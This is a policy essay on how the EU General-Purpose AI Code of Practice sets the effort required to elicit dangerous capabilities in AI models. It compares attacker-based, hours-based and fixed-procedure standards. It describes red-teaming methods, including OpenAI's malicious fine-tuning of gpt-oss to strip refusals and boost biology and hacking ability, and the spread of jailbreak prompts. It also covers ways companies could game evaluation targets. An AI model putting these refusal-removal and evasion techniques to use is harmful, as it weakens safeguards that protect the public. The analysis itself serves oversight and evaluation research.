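By March, the drafters had removed numerical targets from the whole document. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues explain that the targets in several measures close to the one on elicitation were open to "specification gaming", or satisfying the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. They add that targets in the measure on sharing tools might have created perverse incentives.

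The draft's sharing measure would have mattered to the rival laboratory. It required all companies except small and medium-sized ones to share tools and best practices for state-of-the-art evaluation, expressly including elicitation, where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Under the same draft, a signatory that could not express its safety margin as a number could instead invest in further elicitation, enough to account for a possible adversary and foreseeable improvements to the model.

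The final Code of July 2025 has neither the presumption nor the sharing duty. Recital (e) still recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but a recital guides interpretation and does not oblige anyone to share. The final text is stricter than the second draft in other respects. It adds "at least" before "state-of-the-art" and makes minimising deception a duty rather than an aim. The word "fully" survives in one place, Measure 7.3, which requires the Model Report to compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks "with the model fully elicited (pursuant to Appendix 3.2)". "Fully elicited" seems to mean tested to the appendix's standard, because the appendix itself does not require full elicitation.

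Dropping the presumption left companies with less certainty and the AI Office without a ready-made test. But the presumption had defects. It compared techniques without comparing how much they were used, so a company might have matched the best combination on paper while allowing ten attempts where others allowed a hundred. A separate sentence on adequate compute budgets would have had to cover that gap. The phrase "the best-known combination" also implies that there is a single best one, but splitting a budget into short runs, for example, can help on one test and hurt on another. An inspector would have needed to identify the best combination for each kind of task, and perhaps for each model.

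A third weakness is that a company could have relied on the presumption even when everyone knew the best available methods were poor. Without it, the AI Office can ask whether a company did enough to minimise the risk, as well as whether it kept up with others. Dropping the presumption is reasonable if the Office has the expertise to judge whether a company did enough. Otherwise, the presumption was probably the better rule, because the Office could at least have used it to catch a company that didn't use a well-known technique.

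The drafters' plan for the third draft was that providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". Appendix 3.2 falls short of that. A company can tell from it that one bare prompt is too little, but would struggle to tell when a serious testing programme is enough.

### Where the duty stops

Appendix 3.2 applies to the full risk assessments that a signatory carries out before placing a model on the market and when later events require a new assessment. Measure 1.2 also requires "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests at set stages of training, during development and after release. Samwald and colleagues exempt these lighter evaluations from all of Appendix 3.

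The exemption is reasonable for frequent checks, which would be too expensive if each one needed fine-tuning and a large budget. Its weakness is that a signatory uses the results of these light tests, along with monitoring and incident reports, to decide whether to look more closely. If a model in training scores zero on a quick hacking test because its instructions were cut off, the company may see no reason to run a fuller assessment. The full assessment before release should catch the mistake, but until then the company may be working with a more capable model than it realises.

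A second set of exemptions covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a signatory with such a model need not use independent external evaluators, give outside researchers access after release, make the six-monthly updates, or publish the summary. Appendix 3.2 still applies, so the signatory's own tests must meet the elicitation standard.

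Elicitation even affects whether a model qualifies. Its scores on "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, though a signatory may disregard small increases that add no material risk. Testing the new model with too little effort therefore makes it more likely to qualify. The Code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which leads back to Appendix 3, and to leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors. It is not obvious how a benchmark can be light-weight and also meet a state-of-the-art level of elicitation.

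Testing both models with the same effort would not solve the problem either. Suppose both score 40% with a small token budget, but with a large one the reference model scores 50% and the new model 70%. They would look equally safe if tested only with the small budget. Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets than older ones.

Recital (a) contains a more general qualification, in which Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with a less advanced method. A company might cite this to justify a cheaper test. But Appendix 3.2 contains no such exception, so the recital can only influence how the AI Office reads the Appendix. The exception is also nearly circular for dangerous capabilities, because a test with weak elicitation cannot rule out a capability by failing to find it.

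The exception works better where the evidence does not depend on the model's performance. For example, if a risk scenario requires a cloned voice, the company can dismiss it without elicitation when the model produces only text and no available tool would turn that text into the voice. Such cases will be rare for the most advanced models, because people routinely connect them to other software.

Small companies may include less detail in their Model Reports to reflect their size, but this concession does not change the standard of elicitation.

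### What could give the standard content

A company that wants to know the current state of the art has to consult published guidance and experiments. METR and AISI are useful sources partly because neither is a provider. Their methods can be evidence of the state of the art as soon as they are published, although they become best practice only when providers accept them.

The published approaches give testers different tasks. AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments lists techniques to try, METR's guidelines tell the tester to find and fix spurious failures, and Wei and colleagues call for proof that the score has stopped rising.

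A company could satisfy one of these and fail another. If the software cuts off half a model's instructions, the model could score zero on the practice server however many attempts it gets. The flat score would pass the test for a plateau, but METR's procedure would reveal the fault at once. If a model gets its full instructions and fails only because it chooses poor lines of attack, METR's procedure might reveal no spurious failures to repair, while a bigger budget would keep producing new successes. A company could also pass both checks with one scaffold and never try the better one in a list of techniques.

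An inspector would get more from the three together than from any one alone, but none is firm enough to serve as a legal rule without further work. METR itself offered its method only as informed guesswork.

A dispute might arise over token budgets. Suppose a signatory tests for hacking ability with 2.5 million tokens per task and points out that AISI uses the same cap to track progress. The AI Office could reply that AISI's results show this cap greatly understates what the best models can do, and that a much higher one costs little per run. Appendix 3.2 also lists adjusting test-time compute as a method. The signatory would struggle to claim that it had minimised the risk of under-elicitation. It would have a better case on a software test such as SWE-Bench Pro, where a larger budget added almost nothing.

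This suggests that the standard constrains evaluators most where a published measurement shows that an easy improvement in elicitation makes a large difference. In fields with few public experiments, such as help with biological weapons, where much of the work may have to stay confidential, the state of the art is harder to establish and weak elicitation is easier to defend.

The AI Office could supply some of the missing content without an amendment to the Code. Recital (i) requires readers to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with any guidance from the Office, so a guideline on what the Office expects in a hacking test would affect how they interpret the chapter's requirements. International standards could also supply some of this content, as recital (d) allows signatories to rely on them where they cover the same matters.

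When the Code appeared, its safety chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and ongoing guidance from the AI Office between reviews. A list of approved techniques would probably be out of date before two years had passed. Guidance would last longer if it specified what companies should demonstrate, for instance that they had inspected failures and fixed the spurious ones, or that a larger budget no longer changed the result.

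Someone at the AI Office would still have to follow the research closely enough to recognise when a company had fallen behind it. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code, the chairs warned that the Office seemed to lack this capacity. They described its staff as excellent but few and under constant deadlines, and said it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development". They asked for a dedicated foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. Without such staff, the Office would learn about the forefront mainly from the Model Reports of the companies it supervises.

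## Effort set by the adversary or the user to be matched

The two minimum requirements in Appendix 3.2 are that a signatory match the relevant misuse actors (people or groups who might use the model to cause harm) and the expected conditions of use. They are more concrete than the state-of-the-art duty above them, because people can describe the skills, money and tools of attackers and customers without following the latest research.

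### Matching the expected use

The use floor is easier to apply. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, matching the use context includes, for example, testing with equivalent scaffolding or tools. The signatory must take account of AI systems into which it plans to build the model, or has considered building it. It must also take account of existing systems that run on similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

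Suppose a company plans to sell a model through a chat window and tests it on the practice server with a plain command line. If its product team has considered a coding agent that keeps notes and condenses long sessions, the test must include both features. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two puzzle scores suggests how much they could matter. If the company had not considered such an agent, but customers already ran a rival's similar model inside a popular agent program, it would need to test with an equivalent program unless it could rule out the same use of its own model. A company that sells programmers access to its model can seldom rule that out. The glossary's definition of "use" also covers use by the signatory, so agents that a company runs only for its own staff count too.

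Because the duty covers only integrations the signatory knows about, a company might benefit from not looking for others, but other parts of the Code make that harder. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information from beyond the model and suggests market analyses as one method, while Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring software repositories after release. The Model Report must describe both how the signatory expects people to use the model and how it elicited the model's capabilities, so an official can compare the two. A company that expects customers to run agents overnight but stopped its test after twenty steps has not met the minimum.

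### Who chooses the attacker

The misuse floor refers to "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Under Measure 2.2, the signatory writes these scenarios itself and decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be, provided they are "appropriate". The signatory therefore chooses the attacker it has to match. In a hacking scenario, it can match a teenager with a chat account in an afternoon, but matching a criminal gang may take months of work on the same model.

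The Code does limit this choice. Appendix 1.4 lists the risks that every signatory must consider. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, these include the risk that a model lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors and the risk that it increases the impact they can achieve. A novice is the obvious actor for a scenario about barriers, but a scenario about greater impact usually needs someone who is already dangerous. A signatory that wrote only novice scenarios would therefore struggle to call them appropriate. However, the appendix does not specify how skilled or well funded either actor should be.

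The floor also has no effect when a scenario involves no human attacker, because the signatory has nobody to match. Appendix 1.4 includes loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and this can happen without an attacker. In that case, only the use floor and the state-of-the-art duty apply.

### The attacker the Code describes in numbers

The Code is much more precise about attackers who might steal a model's weights. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect the weights, and Measure 6.1 requires them to name the attackers they are protecting against, including "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as operations roughly comparable to one by ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and major cyberattack infrastructure already in place, but no existing access to the target. Because of the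 word "including", signatories must cover these threats and may add stronger attackers.

A company must therefore assume that such a team might try to steal its model. But when it tests what criminals could do with the model, it does not have to assume that a team of the same size and wealth exists.

The Code does not explain the difference, but some reasons are easy to guess. Weight thieves all want the same thing, and security specialists already have ways to grade them. The Code cites as relevant guidance a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. The report sorts attackers into five levels, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. People who might misuse a model vary more, because someone building a biological weapon needs laboratory skills that a hacker doesn't. The drafters had also come to fear that companies could game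 numerical targets.

These reasons help explain the omission but don't justify it well. The Code could define one actor for each listed risk. The worry about gaming applies mainly to measures of the tester's own work, such as hours, which a company can fill with easy tasks. A description of an opponent is harder to game, because the company still has to show that its test would have found what the opponent could find. RAND's ladder is also adaptable, since RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels to research knowledge, which is harder to protect than a file of weights.

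A parallel definition for elicitation might describe a non-state operation that:

- involves about ten people, some with professional experience of adapting language models and some with experience in the field of the harm
- spends several months and up to EUR 1 million, including the cost of compute
- can use any technique that was public or on sale when the signatory ran its tests
- has whatever access to the model its release gives.

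Under such a definition, a company that had used a few hundred hours for fine-tuning would have to explain why more would not have helped. Half of the budget would buy about 110,000 chip-hours at the price Wei and colleagues paid, $36 for eight hours on a high-end chip, if euros and dollars are treated as equal.

### One model and three actors

Suppose a company tests one model on the practice server against three possible actors: a novice, a group and a state team. In the table, the group's resources come from the Code's definition of a weight thief, and the other two actors' resources are invented. The numbers of runs are calculated by assuming that each long run costs $10, the average AISI reported at a limit of 50 million tokens, and that the group spends a tenth of its money on these runs.

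| Actor | Money and time | Techniques with closed access | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | €500, a few weeks of evenings | Copied prompts, ready-made agent software, about 50 long runs | A copy from which someone else has removed the refusals |
| Group of ten | €1 million, several months | Its own scaffold and tools, prompts rewritten after each failure, about 10,000 long runs | Its own refusal removal, fine-tuning on hacking tasks |
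| State team | Tens of millions, two years | All of the above, and everything in the next column if it steals the weights | Large-scale further training, edits to the model's internals |

With closed access, a tester can match the novice in a few days by collecting the prompts that circulate online, installing the best agent software available for purchase and running each task about 50 times. If the developer sells a coding agent, the novice can buy it, so the use floor also raises the level of the attacker with the smallest budget.

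Matching the group takes longer, but it doesn't require paying ten people for several months. The group has to spend part of its time getting past refusals and spreading its requests over many accounts to avoid detection. The developer's testers can skip both steps by using a helpful-only version of the model with no rate limit, but they still have to build a good scaffold, because the group would build one.

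The techniques for the state team depend on how well the company guards its weights. If the company has planned only for non-state attackers and insiders, it has little basis for assuming that a state could not obtain the weights. A scenario with a state actor should then include fine-tuning, even though the company never intended to publish the model. The details of this row would be the hardest to settle, because the experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what the strongest can do.

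Appendix 3.2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of a method, but the minimum levels of effort are mandatory. If an actor in the scenario can fine-tune the model, the signatory must do so too or show that another method brings out as much capability. If the company publishes the weights, it must therefore remove the model's refusals even to match the novice, who can download a modified copy without knowing how to make one. To match the group and the state team, it must also fine-tune the model on hacking tasks.

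The company also loses the controls that limited the number of attempts. NTIA, an American government agency, points out that people can run open weights on their own computers, which makes misuse harder to monitor than when they must use the developer's service. A tester can therefore no longer justify stopping at 50 runs by saying that the developer would have closed the account.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

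OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts the underlying principle that the assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

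The assumed adversary has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but cannot build a model of this quality from scratch. Its budget equals or exceeds that of the Code's ten thieves, who have at most EUR 1 million in total.

The last condition also suggests an upper limit for the misuse floor. A tester could reasonably leave out the few states that can train an equally capable model, because they have little to gain from someone else's.

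The team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, the team then trained gpt-oss to answer expert questions using a web browser. In some exercises, gpt-oss had to find mistakes that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, gpt-oss practised on 264 competition challenges with a command line and a browser.

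The training made a large difference in biology. One test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest.

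The training improved the model's hacking very little. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it completed nothing in simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Training on another model's successful attempts didn't help either.

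Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They add that a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws might manage that many, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The number of attempts a tester should allow therefore depends on the attacker's target as well as their money.

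The study probably went further than its own adversary could in training methods, since the team used OpenAI's most effective internal techniques. In other respects it may have fallen short, as the paper acknowledges. The training data were small and patchy, and the team did not put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. The scaffolds were basic, although earlier published work had shown that more elaborate ones could improve results. A group with a million euros could read that work and build such a scaffold. If the study had to satisfy Appendix 3.2, the basic scaffolds would be the hardest gap to defend, and OpenAI's superior training methods would not obviously make up for them.

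OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. The company had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, took part in some of the biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. This is some independent support for the biology result, but not for the claim that the team tried hard enough to draw out the model's hacking ability.

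### How security certification grades attackers

Evaluators of ordinary security products already have rules for matching an attacker. Common Criteria (2022), the methodology for an international system of product evaluation, grades attackers as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. The grade of attacker that a product is claimed to resist determines how hard the evaluator has to try. The European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme, the EUCC, builds on this system.

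The evaluator looks for weaknesses in the product, attacks them in the role of an attacker of the chosen grade, and rates what a successful attack requires. Five factors count towards the rating:

- the time needed to find and exploit the weakness
- technical expertise
- knowledge of the product's design
- the window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attacker can get
- equipment.

A table assigns values to each factor, and together these values show which grade of attacker could carry out the attack. At the strictest level, the product fails if an attacker graded High or lower could succeed. The evaluator does not have to look for attacks that would need a higher-graded attacker, but must report any they find.

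The same factors can describe elicitation. Copying a jailbreak from a forum takes minutes and needs no expertise or equipment. Fine-tuning a closed model on hacking tasks may take weeks and requires specialists, chips and stolen weights. Publishing the weights removes the need to steal them and most of the difficulty of access, so a weaker attacker can use the same technique.

An elicitation rule could borrow several features of this system. The most useful is the defined attacker, which gives the evaluator a point at which to stop searching. Common Criteria also requires the evaluator to know more as the attacker gets stronger. For a Basic attacker, the evaluator needs the kind of knowledge found in security bulletins and mailing lists. From Enhanced-Basic upwards, the search must include conference papers and university theses. Under a similar rule for AI, a tester matching a novice would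 search public forums, and one matching a funded group would also search the research literature. Common Criteria evaluators must also report their effort, including the approach, set-up and depth of testing, so that others can judge it.

Under Common Criteria, the developer selects the attacker level that suits the product's threats, but must choose from a fixed scale. Anyone who reads the result can then see which attacker the evaluator assumed. The Code could similarly let signatories write their own scenarios but require them to place each misuse actor on a common scale.

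Knowledge of attacks is the hardest part to transfer. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), hosted by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers a single class of product and has its own scoring factors and types of attack. Evaluators can also search public databases of known vulnerabilities. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search if the last one was done 30 days or more before the final report.

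Elicitation techniques are much less well catalogued, and their value varies by task. Removing refusals raised gpt-oss's score on one biology test from zero to above that of the experts, but was irrelevant to its hacking scores. A table that gave refusal removal a single value would be wrong for at least one of those fields. Common Criteria says its own values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjustment for different technologies, so an AI table would not have to be exact, but its compilers would currently have few experiments to work from.

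Certification is also a simpler test, which a product passes or fails depending on whether an attacker of the chosen grade can break it. A capability test produces a success rate, which may keep rising with each extra week of work. Even with an agreed attacker, the tester would have to judge how far that attacker could raise the rate.

### Attackers who improve and attackers who are too weak

One objection to both floors is that they reflect conditions only on the day of the test. A group that can't fine-tune the model well in March may find a free recipe in September. The Code partly addresses this. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 must account for capability improvements after the assessment. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions in which its case for the model's safety would fail, and under Measure 7.6 it must update its Model Report if one of them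 occurs. For example, a signatory could write that its case depends on a certain kind of fine-tuning costing more than €100,000.

A definition of the attacker based on money also needs less updating than one based on technique. As methods improve, EUR 1 million buys more, so a tester who repeats the exercise a year later has to do more to match the attacker under the same definition.

Retesting helps less once the weights are public, because the signatory can't recall the copies. The signatory should therefore try to match the effort of actors over the next few years, with a wider safety margin for techniques not yet invented.

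The other objection is that the weakest plausible actor is the easiest to match, and a company under pressure to release will tend to judge that actor the most relevant. The requirement that scenarios be appropriate helps a little, as does the state-of-the-art duty, which applies whatever actor the company chooses. A company that chooses novices also has to look for what the luckiest of them would find, and for whatever more skilled people have published for them to use. If 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of finding a prompt that works, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%, and whoever does can post it for the others.

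Even so, the AI Office would have to challenge weak scenarios case by case, without a figure to cite. The drafters solved the same problem for weight security by naming an attacker that every signatory must include. If they did this for misuse, a company could still test against a novice, but it would also have to test against the group of ten wherever such a group could plausibly cause the harm.

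## Effort set in hours, compute and fixed procedures

Even with agreement on which attacker to assume, a tester still has to judge how much work is enough. Drafters can make the rule easier to check by prescribing the hours, compute or test steps instead. A December 2024 draft of the EU Code did this for elicitation, but the drafters had dropped the approach by March 2025.

### The 75% target

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) proposed a parity test. For the most severe risks, signatories would roughly match the elicitation effort they spent on their leading non-safety research projects. They could do proportionally less for lower risks.

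Two "potential" key performance indicators (KPIs) set numerical targets for this. For tests used as evidence for the highest risk tiers, the target for engineering hours on elicitation was 75%, "as compared to the largest internal non-safety project". For lower tiers it was 33%. The drafters described all their KPIs as preliminary and gave no reason for either figure in their note on the changes to this part of the draft. Neither target made an exception for small companies, although several neighbouring ones did, possibly because a target tied to a company's own largest project already requires fewer hours from a smaller company.

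Suppose that a company's largest project took 40,000 engineering hours, about a year's work for 24 people, and that the company relies on ten evaluations for its highest risk tiers. The draft supports at least three calculations of what it owes:

| Reading | Calculation | Hours owed |
|---|---|---|
| One total, shared by all ten evaluations | 75% of 40,000 | 30,000 |
| A full share for each evaluation | 10 × 30,000 | 300,000 |
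| One total, compared only with the project's own elicitation work (say 4,000 hours) | 75% of 4,000 | 3,000 |

On the more plausible reading of the KPI, a company would have to spend 30,000 hours on each model, or 3,000 on each evaluation, although the text doesn't settle it. This reading takes the KPI's "average percentage" as an average over the company's Model Reports. Another KPI in the same draft supports it, because it was the average number of certain forms of evidence "used in a Model Report". The phrase "average percentage" by itself favours a full share for each evaluation, because an average needs several percentages. But that would come to more than seven times the hours of the largest project, and it is hard to believe the drafters wanted this.

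The lowest figure comes from the measure itself, which compared the evaluators' elicitation only with the elicitation done within the project. On a large project, most of the work may go into data and computing infrastructure, and only a small part into getting the best performance out of the finished model. The KPI instead compared the evaluators' elicitation with the whole project. A company and an inspector could therefore have disagreed by a factor of a hundred, each with some support in the text.

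Averaging can also hide an evaluation that received no work. If each evaluation had its own percentage, a company with two evaluations could spend 60,000 hours on one and none on the other, and still report an average of 75%.

### Who objected, and what the drafters did

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, thought most of the draft was feasible for large companies. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he estimated that a company with mature safety work would need at most three more employees to comply. His one exception was the elicitation targets, which he wrote would force companies either to nearly double their engineering staff or to cut other work dramatically. He suspected that the drafters had underestimated the size of a company's largest project, training the next model, which might employ dozens or even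 hundreds of people.

Whether the staff would nearly double depends on how the requirement is read. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and 50 of them work on the largest project. If all the evaluations share one total, the company needs the equivalent of about 38 engineers for them. If each of ten evaluations needs a full share, it needs 375. Brundage's estimate fits the shared total only if almost every engineer works on the largest project. He was right that the burden could be very large, but the ambiguity was at least as serious a defect as the percentage.

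Microsoft objected for a different reason. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, it argued that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current approaches to risk assessment. It said this would discourage companies from developing new techniques and from automating work such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft preferred "more outcome-oriented approaches". Its German subsidiary sent the comments to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

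Google's German subsidiary filed a similarly critical paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which states that the draft's KPIs "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real model safety. Google objected to the KPIs in general and did not mention elicitation. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also singled out the elicitation measure. Its *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* quotes the measure's wording on budgets and parity as an example of the complexity that the second draft added for providers.

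The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed every KPI, "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final text. This draft and the previous one aimed to make measures hard to circumvent, for example by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, and engineering hours are a proxy for thoroughness.

### How well the objections hold up

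Measuring effort in hours gives slow work more credit than fast work, even when the slow work achieves less. OpenAI tripled its score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings, which can't have taken many hours. An engineer who spots such a fault in a morning adds four hours to the total, while a colleague who spends six weeks on the wrong problem adds 240.

Microsoft's point about automation is weaker against a ratio than against a fixed number of hours. If better tools halve the hours needed for both commercial work and elicitation, the largest project falls to 20,000 hours and the target to 15,000, so automating doesn't make the target harder to meet. The ratio penalises a company only if it automates elicitation faster than its commercial work. That could happen, since a machine can repeat an attack thousands of times, and the company would then have a reason to keep people on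 unnecessary work to meet the target.

Relabelling is a more serious problem because a company could use it both to lower the target and to inflate the hours counted towards it. The company could split its 40,000-hour project into two of 20,000 hours, which would halve the target. It could also move 10,000 hours of refusal training from the model project to a safety team, which would reduce the target from 30,000 hours to 22,500. To inflate the hours counted, it could classify work on its coding agent as elicitation for a hacking test.

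That last move can be honest, because a scaffold built for a coding agent may be the best one for the practice server, and Brundage argued that companies do and should blend safety work with other work. But an hours target doesn't distinguish a company that used its product scaffold in the hacking test from one that only entered the hours on the same timesheet.

AI agents make hours a doubtful measure of effort. If one engineer spends an eight-hour day supervising fifty agents that write scaffolds, run attacks and read the logs, the engineer works eight hours and the agents work 400. Counting only human hours would then be a very poor measure of how much testing took place. But if agent hours count too, a company with 1,000 agents can reach 30,000 hours in under four working days, whether or not the agents do anything useful.

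Compute is a better unit for work done by agents, since a company can measure it from its own logs. It has the opposite weakness, because it records how long a model ran but not whether anyone set the test up properly. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the cheaper runs scored higher at every reasoning setting. A compute minimum would rule out a test that stopped too early, but a tester could still meet it with software that cut off half the model's instructions.

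Microsoft's alternative is also difficult to apply, because elicitation should produce a score close to what the model could really do, and nobody can directly observe whether it has. A regulator can at least partly check whether a security system kept attackers out, but can't check whether a test missed an ability that has never appeared. Drafters turn to inputs for this reason.

### The case for a parity test

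The parity test would have been more useful without the percentages. A regulator often can't tell how well a model could perform with serious effort, but the company's work to sell the model already shows what serious effort looks like.

Suppose a company announces a coding score obtained using 16 million tokens per task, ten attempts and a scaffold that three engineers tuned for two months. Its test on the practice server used 2.5 million tokens, one attempt and a basic scaffold. An inspector can ask why the two differ without any special knowledge of the research. The company may be able to justify the single attempt, for instance because a real server would lock the attacker out after one failure, but it will find the weaker scaffold much harder to explain.

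Companies also have a financial reason not to game a comparison of this kind, because the easiest way to lower the standard is to put less work into the product, which loses sales. The standard rises without any amendment because competition forces companies to keep improving how they present their models. The comparison also avoids the argument over whose hours count, since the inspector compares methods and settings.

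Parity with commercial effort leaves gaps that a drafter would need to fill separately. No product team removes a model's refusals or fine-tunes it to attack networks, so a company could match its commercial effort and still leave out two of the most important techniques. Work on a chemistry assistant offers some comparison for a weapons test, but a company that sells only a coding agent has no close commercial counterpart. A company that puts little effort into its products would also have to put only a little into its safety tests, although the misuse floor in the final Code would still apply.

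The final Code has no general parity test. Its use floor covers some of the same cases, but not a special set-up that a company builds only to win a benchmark. A duty to explain any difference between the two kinds of test would close that gap. The duty could be written in a sentence or two and wouldn't need to set a percentage.

### Time, budgets and staff in Appendix 3.4

Appendix 3.4 of the final Code keeps much of the second draft's other wording on resources and also covers access to the model. Evaluation teams must have adequate staff and adequate compute budgets, including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They must also have enough engineering support to inspect the results for software bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the score. This last requirement is valuable because it names a specific task, so an inspector can ask who read the transcripts and what they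 found.

The only number given for effort is an amount of time. Teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

Twenty business days is far less than the effort described in the second draft. A team of five, working eight hours a day, would put in 800 hours in that time. To reach 3,000 hours for one evaluation, a company would need 19 people, and to reach 30,000 it would need 188. The twenty days also cover the whole evaluation, so a team that spends twelve days building the test and three analysing the results has five left to draw out the model's abilities.

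The 20-day figure is only an example, so a company that allows ten days has not automatically broken the Code, but it does have to explain why its case differs from most. An official can check the dates without understanding the test. The figure doesn't cover the size of the team, so a company could give one junior engineer 20 days, and an official would have to use the separate requirement of adequate staffing to show that this was too little.

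Calendar time works better than working hours as a minimum requirement when agents do the engineering. As agents improve, a team can try more in the same 20 days, so the requirement becomes more demanding over time, provided that the company also supplies the compute. A minimum period also protects evaluators from a release date that leaves them only a weekend for testing, but it doesn't measure the quality of their work.

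The appendix treats staff qualifications similarly, listing indicative examples such as a doctorate or equivalent research or engineering experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method for the risk, or three years' work in a relevant field. Microsoft had opposed stricter language in the third draft. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that qualifications such as a PhD favoured one type of assessor without evidence that they led to better evaluations, and that in large organisations one team may design an evaluation and another run it.

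That is a fair objection to a compulsory degree, since the person best at getting a model into a practice server may not have one. It is less persuasive given that Microsoft had also opposed the second draft's expectation that external evaluators receive sufficient time, engineering support and compute, which any evaluator needs, whatever their background.

### A fixed test for children's packaging

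Some older laws fix a tester's effort much more precisely. The United States requires child-resistant packaging for many medicines and household poisons, and a federal regulation, 16 CFR 1700.20, prescribes the test almost word for word. The subjects are children aged 42 to 51 months, whom the tester takes in pairs:

1. The tester gives each child a package and asks the child to open it. The children have five minutes.
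2. If a child hasn't succeeded, the tester opens a package in front of them at normal speed.
3. If a child hasn't yet tried using their teeth, the tester says once that they may.
4. The children have another five minutes.

This is a small-scale elicitation procedure. The demonstration shows the child a technique they may not have thought of, and the remark about teeth removes a reluctance that might have hidden what they could do. A child who has learned not to bite things is like a model that refuses a task it could perform.

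At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration. To allow for the extra help, the law requires that at least 80% must still have failed by the end. It therefore sets a different threshold for each level of elicitation, which few rules about AI testing do.

The regulation also guards against a package passing by luck in a small sample. The tester starts with 50 children, and the package passes at once if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes or 15 or more in the full ten. If the result falls in between, the tester adds further groups of 50, up to 200 children, at which point the limits for passing are 30 and 40. The early limits, 6% and 10%, are stricter than the final ones, 15% and 20%, so a bad package is less likely to pass because of a lucky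 result in the first group.

A fixed procedure works here because the children being tested change very little. Four-year-olds today have much the same hands and teeth as those of the 1970s, when the basic procedure was set, and a child who finds a better way to open a bottle can't quickly spread it to large numbers of others. The children tested also closely resemble those the law protects.

The law can also allow a package to pass even if one child in five opens it, because a child who opens a bottle endangers mainly that child, and the packaging is only one of several protections. A model that gave one user in five working help with a biological weapon would be a catastrophe, and even one successful user could be enough to cause one.

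### Minimum time for tests on banks

The EU's rules for financial firms are a closer comparison, because attackers of banks do invent new methods. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for the sector since January 2025, requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate real criminal or state groups and attack the firm's live systems, and most of its staff don't know about the test.

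The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the scope and complexity of the test call for it. That is about 60 business days, three times the period in Appendix 3.4, not counting preparation or the final report. The length makes the test more realistic, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to move slowly.

The rules also allow for the test's limited time. If the testers get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, the few people at the firm who know about the test may give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them continue. A real group might have spent another six months getting past the same obstacle, but with this help the testers can find out within 12 weeks what that group could have done next.

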